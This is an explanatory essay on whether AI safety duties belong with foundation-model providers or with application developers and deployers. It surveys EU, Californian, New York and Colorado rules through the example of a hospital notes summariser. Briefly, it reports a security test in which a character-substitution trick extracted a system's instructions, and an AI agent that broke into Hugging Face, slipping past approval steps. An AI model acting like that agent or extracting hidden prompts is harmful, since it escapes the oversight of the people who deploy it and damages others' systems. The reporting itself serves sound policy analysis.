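# Governing AI at the model provider or at the application, and the case for oversight independent of the provider

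## Foundation models, applications and the companies in between

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude are examples. Few companies can afford to make one. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer conservatively estimate that developing a model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, costs around a hundred million dollars. Building a product on a finished model costs far less, and thousands of organisations do it. For example, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that a Microsoft service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by late 2023.

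Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about which of these organisations should have safety duties. They also disagree about whether a hospital or a bank can check the AI it uses without relying on the company that made the underlying model. Both disputes depend on who does what in making an AI product.

A provider develops a foundation model and supplies it to others. An application developer builds a product for a particular use on top of that model, and a deployer puts the product into use. The model and its provider make up the model layer, while the products, their developers and their deployers make up the application layer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation upstream of another when it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and calls the recipient downstream. Chip makers and the people who label training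 data are far upstream. Starting from 36 large model providers, the paper uses more than 13,000 public documents to map links among about 9,700 organisations. The map looks more like a network than a chain, because the same organisation can be upstream in one relationship and downstream in another, and because users' data often flows back to improve the models.

### A tool that summarises doctors' notes

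Several organisations can share the work behind one AI product. For example, a provider trains a general model, a software company turns it into a tool that summarises doctors' notes, and a hospital deploys the tool. This example comes from *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an opinion piece in Fast Company Middle East by a researcher who studies how safety rules affect firms in this position. In a survey described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, 31.5% of US hospitals reported using generative AI inside the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' files.

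The provider chooses the training data, trains the model and then does safety training, which teaches the model to refuse some requests and handle others with care. It also runs general evaluations, writes the documentation and can place filters around the model on its own servers. But it cannot anticipate every clinical use, and it does not normally learn whether a doctor relied on a summary or what happened to the patient.

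The software company works on everything between the model and the doctor's screen. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model with every request. It also builds the retrieval step, which selects the records the model receives, and adds guardrails, which are filters or rules that check inputs, outputs or the system's actions. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for such a tool, also converts the selected records to a standard form and lets the customer choose where the software processes patient data. The company can test the product on clinical cases and monitor its errors.

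A downstream company may also be able to fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) treats fine-tuning as joint production, in which the provider supplies the model and computing power, and the downstream company supplies data and expertise from its field. Even then, the company usually has no say over the original training data and cannot examine the model as it would one of its own. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) points out that a developer who must explain a prediction may therefore have to base that explanation on those the upstream companies provide.

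Results from Canvas Medical, a health software company, suggest how much an application's quality can depend on the foundation models it uses. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, tested seven versions of a Canvas product that turns recordings of consultations into entries in the patient's chart. They ran each version on 823 cases, using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and scored the results against written criteria. Three rounds of changes to prompts, guardrails, data formats and the detection of instructions left the median score at 83–84%, about where it had started. The next version used newer foundation models, and the median rose to 94.7% and the lower quartile from 58.5% to 81.0%. Shah and colleagues infer that better models improved quality more than their own engineering alone, though the evidence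 comes from one product and the scores do not measure patients' health.

Canvas could fix other faults itself. One clinician complained that a note had recorded the psychiatric history of a patient's father as the patient's own. The team traced such mistakes to vague instructions in a prompt. It rewrote the prompt and switched speech-to-text suppliers, and complaints of this kind then fell.

The hospital decides who may use the tool, what training they need and whether a clinician must check each summary against the notes. Only the hospital sees the notes, the summary and the patient together. But it may have very little control over the tool itself, as physicians at UC San Diego Health found when they tested a summariser from Epic, a large vendor of health-record software, in August and September 2024. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*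 (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and used one fixed prompt for every site. It could handle at most 8,192 tokens (the units of text a language model processes, often fragments of words) of input and output combined. In one case that left room for only two notes. Models with much higher limits existed by then, but the hospital had to take the tool as the vendor supplied it.

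Ten physicians commented on 147 summaries. Reviewers who sorted the comments found 71 favourable remarks, 46 reports of missing information, 27 of problems with the token limit and 5 of false statements. In one summary, a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, was "moderate", but it was "severe" in the cardiology note. The physician could not change the model or the prompt but, according to Kahl and colleagues, is responsible for catching such an error and would be liable for acting on it.

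Clinicians at NYU Langone Health, another Epic customer, were in much the same position. Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025) write in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* that users could not see exactly which version of GPT-4 they were using. The hospital could not edit the prompt either and had to raise problems in regular discussions with the vendor. Clinicians flagged 13 of 444 summaries as inaccurate or invented. One summary wrongly stated that a patient was not taking anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots). Hospital staff and Epic engineers reviewed the flagged summaries together. This safeguard works only if someone reads the original notes, and 5 of the 22 clinicians said they sometimes skipped them. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), which draws on assessments by staff at a London hospital, notes that hospitals have limited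 guidance on monitoring drift in a model's behaviour after launch.

Faults can also arise from the way components interact. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, a classifier from an outside supplier labels the case a crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response, so a passing moment of stress ends in a formal report. Each party typically sees and controls only the components it manages, so a test of the whole application might reveal the bad outcome without showing its cause.

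### How an application reaches a model

How an application reaches the model also affects what the provider can see and control. In the most direct arrangement, the software company sends each request over the internet to the provider's servers through an application programming interface (API) and gets text back. The model stays with the provider, which can filter the traffic, monitor it within the limits of its contracts, and refuse service.

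Many customers use models through a cloud company instead. AWS's *Data protection* page explains that Amazon copies each provider's software into accounts that Amazon alone operates, so the provider has no access to customers' prompts, the model's answers or the logs. These arrangements can change. An earlier version of AWS's *Data retention* page described a setting, compulsory for certain models, that let Amazon share customers' data with the provider. Amazon now lists that setting as a legacy option. Some providers make human review a condition of access, so under a newer option Amazon's staff review the content. AWS's *Data retention* page for its European cloud states that this content does not go to the provider.

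According to Microsoft's *Data privacy* page, Microsoft staff analyse prompts and outputs for signs of abuse, and some customers can apply to modify this monitoring. A company can also sell access to a model that another company runs. Anthropic runs the Claude models that Microsoft sells, while Microsoft handles identity and billing, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn, which is a weaker source than a contract.

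A provider can also publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model without the provider, as with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026. A hospital could run such a model on its own machines, so its patients' notes would never have to leave the building. Williams and colleagues observe that developers can make deeper changes to an open model, and that its maker is less likely to oversee them. However, Neumann and Singh point out that the software around an open model can remain a black box to the people who use it.

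Some companies both provide models and deploy applications. OpenAI is a research lab and model provider that also deploys its own application, ChatGPT. It sells API access to firms that make medical software, and it also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) tell users of that product to verify its output and exercise independent judgment. Epic started with applications and is moving into models. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption* reports that the company, whose software runs in more than 3,700 hospitals by its own count, has unveiled a medical foundation model.

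Deployers can also build applications. The Duke University health system developed and runs its own record-search tool, Scout, on models it does not make. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Duke controls the retrieval and the logs, and each claim in an answer links to the record behind it. Duke's staff could write their own prompts, whereas a UC San Diego physician who wanted a different prompt depended on the vendor to write one. "Provider", "developer" and "deployer" are therefore best read as roles in a particular product. Fine-tuning makes these roles even harder to separate, and the law defines them in its own ways.

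### Three questions about a safety rule

People often ask whether safety belongs with the provider or with the application. That runs together three questions:

- Whom does the rule legally bind?
- Who judges whether they have met it?
- Where in the system does the check operate?

The parties a rule binds, the place where its check happens and the body that enforces it can all be different. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review an AI-generated medical recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The rule binds the software company and the hospital by contract. The review happens in the clinic, where the reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation. Anthropic's own Safeguards Team monitors compliance and enforces the rule. A legislature could adopt the same rule and have a health inspectorate enforce it, and the review would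 still happen in the clinic.

Duke used a different arrangement, in which Scout's reviewers worked for the same health system as its developers but in other offices, and none worked for the company that made the model. The information security office reviewed Scout for four months before Duke opened it to 8,306 eligible accounts in July 2026. Testers tried and failed to pull data from one patient's record into another's. They found that an unusual character-substitution trick could extract more of the system's instructions than Duke intended, and that the audit logs needed to be independently verifiable. Scout's developers fixed the first problem and began sending the logs to a separate system to fix the second. The compliance office and a committee on clinical algorithms then gave their confirmation.

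Some model providers require reviews of customer content, but Amazon conducts them and does not share the content with those providers.

An argument that answers one of these questions may not answer the others. A hospital knows its patients best, which is a reason to have a check there, but this does not determine who should be liable when the check fails. Likewise, a provider's ability to pay for testing does not make it the right judge of the results.

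### Governance of a provider and by a provider

"Regulating the model layer" can mean governance of the provider, where the law binds the provider, as the EU's AI Act does with its duties for makers of general-purpose models, or governance by the provider, where the provider's own terms and filters bind everyone downstream. Anthropic's policy, for example, covers businesses that use its API, customers who reach Claude through cloud companies or authorised resellers, and the end users of products that include Claude. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer, slow the service or end it.

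OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid customers to offer tools that give tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also require human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in medicine. A platform that gives others direct access to OpenAI's models needs the company's approval, but a product that only uses a model for its own features does not. OpenAI controlled applications more closely until November 2022, when it stopped requiring developers to register them and switched to monitoring for violations. No legislature was involved in that decision, and a provider can tighten its rules again in the same way.

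These private rules have gaps that matter for the notes tool. Anthropic exempts internal summarisation that is not itself the final recommendation, so the human-review rule probably doesn't cover a summary that a doctor reads before deciding on treatment, though it would cover a version that proposed a change of dose. The mistake over aortic stenosis at UC San Diego involved another company's model, but it occurred in the sort of summary that Anthropic exempts.

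The law can also work through a provider's private rules. One option Williams and colleagues discuss is to require providers to reduce the risks from downstream changes to their models, for instance by restricting which changes customers may make. The law would bind only the provider, and the software company would see its effect as a new clause in its contract or a setting it could no longer change. This method depends on the provider controlling access to the model. Once the provider has published the weights, it can no longer cut off access or monitor use, and it has little means of governing the model beyond the terms of the licence.

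## What a rule can attach to

Every legal duty has a trigger, a fact that brings the duty into play. Lawmakers who write rules for AI have chosen triggers of four kinds:

- A rule attaches to the model when its trigger is a property of the model, such as the amount of computation that went into training it.
- It attaches to the company when the trigger is a property of the business, such as its revenue or research budget.
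- It attaches to the application or use when the trigger is the job a product does, such as screening job applicants.
- It attaches to the single action when the trigger is one step a system is about to take, such as making a payment.

The trigger does not determine who must comply, and some laws combine triggers. Terminology also varies. In the EU's AI Act, "provider" means the maker of a foundation model in some articles and the maker of a finished AI system in others, so the software company behind a notes tool is also a "provider".

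### The model

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that supply "general-purpose AI models", its term for foundation models. Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The provider must document the model, give downstream developers the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act also covers providers based outside the EU that place models on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Providers that release open-weight models under a free and open licence are exempt from the duties to document the model and inform downstream developers, unless the model belongs to the Act's higher tier.

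That tier is for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also put a model below that threshold in the tier on other grounds, including how many businesses use it. Providers of these models must test them (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists the risks, which include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

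These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. Enforcement began only on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

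The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. The Commission has also opened a channel through which application developers can report a model provider they suspect of breaking the rules.

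Most large providers have signed a voluntary code of practice, which they can use to demonstrate compliance. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign, but the duties bind all of these providers whether or not they signed.

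These rules were nearly left out of the Act. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 sorted AI systems by use and had no separate duties for foundation models. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the European Parliament added some, and by November 2023 disagreement over them had stalled the negotiations. France, Germany and Italy argued that the risk lay in applications more than in the technology, and wanted providers to regulate themselves through mandatory codes of conduct. The Commission and Spain, which was chairing the talks among member states, backed two tiers of duties.

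Stanford CRFM, a university research centre on foundation models, recorded the other parties' positions in the last days of the talks. Mistral AI, a French provider, complained about the cost of compliance. DigitalEurope, an industry group, opposed the two tiers. An alliance of small and medium-sized technology firms wanted duties on foundation models, and so did the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and many civil society groups. The split among companies is what one would expect if each wanted others to carry the burden.

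Stanford CRFM proposed a compromise in which every commercial provider would publish basic facts about its models, and only models with a large effect on society would face audits and tougher testing. It suggested measuring that effect by the number of users or downstream applications. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on two tiers but divided them mainly by computation, with user numbers as one of the grounds on which the Commission can designate a model for the upper tier. A provider can estimate a model's computation before release but can count its users only afterwards.

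### The company

California's legislature also began by trying to regulate models. Senate Bill 1047, which it passed in August 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to comply.

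Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and much of his veto message was about which models it covered. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model, without considering whether it worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He still wanted to regulate AI before a catastrophe happened, with rules that were based on evidence about how AI systems were developing and could keep up with them.

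In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) agree that the trigger was wrong but conclude instead that regulation should apply to the company. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more computing power to work through a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many of the leading models of the time at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. If capability comes partly from computation at the time of use, training computation alone doesn't fully measure it.

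The computation count is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include computation spent on generating artificial training data, or on a training run that failed and had to restart. If a model keeps learning after release, it would be hard to separate training from use. States could answer these questions differently, so that the same model would be covered in one state and exempt in another, and companies would have a reason to keep their models just under the threshold.

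Their third objection is that some dangers come from how a company behaves. Thieves might steal a valuable algorithm that the company guarded badly, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. A company might also use a powerful model internally, for instance to trade on financial markets, without ever selling it. A rule about the properties of models would not cover the first two cases, and a rule about products on the market would cover none of the three. They think AI companies are more like banks than drug makers. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, whereas one failure inside a bank can make a sound financial product risky overnight.

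Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer it as an illustration, and allow that a legislature could choose another sum or count only spending on computing. A spending threshold would spare start-ups and would probably need less frequent revision than a computing threshold. But a company that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model would escape the rule until its spending rose above the threshold.

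Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, a successor to the vetoed bill, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It combines a model trigger with a company trigger, although people often call it a law about companies. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

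All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal model use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers. The duty on internal use addresses one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaints, but their objection to counting training computation applies to this law as much as to the vetoed bill.

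New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

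### The application or use

The AI Act's "high-risk" rules attach to a system's purpose. They cover systems whose purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes uses in employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They also cover systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, and already need an outside assessment under the laws in Annex I, as many medical devices do. A system on the Annex III list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but its developer must document that judgment and register the system.

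Most of the duties fall on the application developer. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, keep technical records, write instructions, design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it suitably accurate and secure. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and assign competent people to oversee it.

None of this is in force yet. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. According to the regulation's preamble, the delay was needed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

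The delay gives companies more time to market high-risk systems that will be exempt from the rules. A system already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until its design changes significantly, as will further units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but a private company that installs a hiring tool in November 2027 and never changes its design significantly could stay outside the rules indefinitely.

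The Omnibus also prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and this prohibition has applied since 2 December 2026. A developer breaks it by supplying a system that is meant to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system in order to make the material.

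In 2024, Colorado passed the best-known American law on high-risk uses. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI, and deployers to assess the impact of their systems. The state repealed it on 14 May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect on 30 June, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

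The new law applies when automated technology processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The decision must concern one of seven areas:

- education
- employment
- housing
- finance and lending
- insurance
- health care
- essential government services

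Developers must describe their technology's intended uses, the kinds of training data and the known limits, and tell deployers about material updates. Deployers must notify people that they use the technology. Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, the deployer must explain the technology's role in it. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

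The law also settles part of the dispute over who pays. In suits under the state's discrimination laws, courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to each company's share in the violation. A contract that shifts one company's share to the other is generally void.

The Colorado law's exemptions show how much depends on the definition of a use. A tool that only summarises information for a human reviewer is exempt, provided that it adds no score, recommendation or other inference that influences the outcome. Hospitals subject to federal health-privacy law are mostly exempt, although they must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. A general chatbot is exempt if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use, so a provider can help keep its chatbot outside the law through its own terms.

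### The single action

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking steps of its own, such as searching files, sending messages or paying bills. An agent may take thousands of harmless steps before taking a harmful one, so a label on the whole product is a crude guide to when someone should intervene.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, advises organisations that deploy agents to limit the tools and data each agent can reach, and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. The need for approval depends on what the action would do. It applies to actions that are hard to undo, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment, and to high-stakes actions, such as changing sensitive records. The framework also recommends testing agents before use, monitoring them afterwards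 and checking that the people who approve actions have not started approving everything without scrutiny. It is voluntary and carries no penalties, though organisations remain answerable under existing law for what their agents do.

Binding rules of this kind exist in laws that regulate uses of AI. Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, a deployer that uses AI to identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits will generally not be allowed to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Colorado's right to human review also applies to individual decisions. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the system's output.

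An approval rule works only if the agent cannot bypass it. Soares reports that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI development platform. This was described as the first reported case of an agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. A list of actions that need approval would not by itself have stopped an agent that found a way around the approval step.

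### Federal attempts to override state law

The American rules above are all state laws, and the federal government has spent a year trying to displace such laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the attempts. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the agency has no power to override state law.

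In June 2026 U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI but let them keep regulating how it is used. In place of the state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. Under that draft Colorado could have kept much of its law, while California and New York would have lost theirs for those three years.

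The two representatives' later FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would not affect state rules for deployers and users. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January. As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides these state laws.

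### Hard cases

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that fine-tunes someone else's foundation model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company cannot find out that figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. The new provider's documentation duties cover only what it changed.

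Few companies will come near these figures. As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens of doctors' notes would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a fiftieth of the lower figure. Yet that training could change how the model treats every patient's record, and even a small amount of fine-tuning may weaken a model's refusals. The guideline measures the amount of computation, which is easier to verify than a change in behaviour.

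Laws about uses have a different test. In Colorado, a company becomes a developer if it deliberately changes a general tool's intended use so that the tool influences consequential decisions, and if it sells the result. This applies even if the company only rewrote the tool's instructions. The original maker is then no longer responsible as a developer. The AI Act has a similar rule for anyone who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The same software company could therefore have all the duties of an application developer and none of those of a model provider.

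A provider that sells its own application, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, has duties at both layers. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises most applications built on a model developed by the same company or another in its group. If an independent firm sold the same product on the same model, a national authority would supervise the firm and the AI Office would supervise only OpenAI. A national authority would supervise a hospital that used either product. Exceptions include regulated products, so national authorities would supervise a version of ChatGPT sold as a medical device. A national authority that suspects a breach in an application the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

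Newsom worried about small models in high-stakes uses. For example, a start-up with little revenue might sell a bank a credit-scoring tool built on a language model that took 10²² operations to train. The model is too small to count under the Commission's test, and the start-up is far below the thresholds in California and New York, so only rules about the use apply. Colorado's will bind both the start-up and the bank from January 2027 if the score affects who gets a loan. The EU's will follow in December 2027, unless the tool is already on the market by then and its design stays much the same.

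The notes tool can fall outside nearly all of these rules, whatever the size of its model. Summarising records is not in itself a use listed in Annex III, and Colorado exempts both the task and most hospitals. The EU would treat the tool as high-risk if it qualified as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which is more likely if it recommends a treatment than if it only summarises the record. If the tool ran on a large model, that model's provider would still have duties, but they concern the model in general. None of these laws would require anyone to check whether a summary had described a severe heart condition as moderate.

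## The argument for putting duties on model providers

People who want the law to bind model providers mostly worry about large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and less about errors in a patient's notes. Their argument has four premises:

- Some dangerous capabilities exist in a foundation model before anyone builds an application on it.
- Only the provider can test for them early and change the training.
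- There are few providers and thousands of downstream companies.
- One repair to a model reaches every product that uses it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out much of this argument. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They defined "frontier" models as highly capable foundation models that could threaten public safety. Such models might have unexpected dangerous capabilities, their safeguards might fail, and the capabilities might spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. The authors proposed safety standards, reporting duties and government enforcement, with licences only for the riskiest work. They did not think the models of 2023 posed such a threat yet.

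Anthropic thinks the danger has now arrived. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. The company's proposed framework (Anthropic, 2026) would require large developers to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would publish a review of each developer's risk report, and the government would have some way to block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

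### Dangerous capabilities before any application

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the model's ability to find these flaws to its general skill at coding and reasoning, so the ability did not depend on anyone building a hacking product.

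The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, rejects the argument that models should be regulated because of what they can do. He argues that a model is a mathematical function and cannot hurt anyone until someone uses it. People who make computers or paper do not have to ensure that nobody will ever use them for harm. Howard would instead regulate high-risk uses and require disclosure and safety checks when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

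Howard is right that the harm happens at the point of use, but it may not be possible to prevent it there. A regulator can find and fine a bank or a hospital, but criminals and hostile governments do not register their uses of AI. Anderljung and colleagues point out that rules for a few safety-critical sectors would miss them. Protecting infrastructure can also depend on what the provider does first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to major technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software, and keeping the model from general release gave them time to do this.

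This premise covers only some harms. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that a company's staff and a propagandist can both use a model's skill at writing persuasive text, and that the provider may not be able to tell these uses apart while developing the model. The premise is a strong reason to test a model for hacking ability, but a much weaker reason to expect its provider to prevent a mistake in a cardiology summary.

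### What only the provider can do

In late 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, a group that included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote to the German government. They argued that only providers know a model's training data, the design of its guardrails and its likely weaknesses, and that if providers do not deal with the model's severe risks, nobody will. Marcus quotes the letter in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*.

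Outsiders can test a model if they have access to it, but they cannot retrain it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release and before the planned publication of its weights. Similarly, under Anthropic's framework, outside evaluators would assess the risk and the developer would have to reduce it.

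Testing before release also misses some of what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues give examples of users discovering this later. Some found that models solved problems better when told to reason step by step, and years after GPT-3's launch, one found a meaningless string of letters that made it malfunction. Anderljung and colleagues argue that providers should therefore keep testing after release, for example by repeating a shorter risk assessment every three months, and should be able to withdraw a model quickly.

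Even a provider that does all this will lack some of the knowledge it needs. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that providers generally have more expertise and money, while application developers and deployers understand the setting better. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) calls providers indispensable for evaluating capabilities, but warns lawmakers not to treat providers' duties as a complete substitute for authority downstream. For example, a provider may be the right company to decide whether a model is safe to release, but that decision does not settle whether a bank's agent should make a particular payment.

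### Few providers, many downstream companies

Another open letter that Marcus quotes estimated that duties on makers of high-impact models would cover fewer than 20 organisations worldwide, compared with thousands of potential deployers in the EU. An agency could get to know 20 companies well, but not every firm that builds or uses a chatbot. The signatories added that smaller companies could not fix a model's underlying flaws even if the law required them to.

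There are few providers because training is expensive, and that could change. Anderljung and colleagues say that if millions of people could afford to make a highly capable model, it might be better to regulate how models are used and protect against dangerous uses. Howard thought in 2023 that this was already starting to happen. He put the cost of a frontier model at about $100 million, which thousands of large companies could afford, and suggested that volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train one.

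Anthropic's proposal would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, provided they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, Anthropic suggests a threshold based on what the model can do. That would cover the right models, but a regulator would need to test a model before knowing whether the rules applied, and could have to watch many more developers.

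### One repair for every product

A provider that hosts its own model can change the model or its filters centrally, and customers on the current version get the improvement without doing anything. Customers on older versions may not get it, as with the summariser at UC San Diego.

Mistakes at the provider level affect as many users as fixes do. The Next Web describes a June 2026 government export-control order that restricted access to two Anthropic models by nationality. Anthropic could not practically enforce the restriction on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, including for users the order did not cover.

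One reply is to limit the power to intervene. One option in Anthropic's framework is an agency that could act only on a short list of violations and would have to ask a court to impose the remedy, with temporary measures for emergencies. These limits would make a mistaken shutdown less likely, but they would also slow a justified one.

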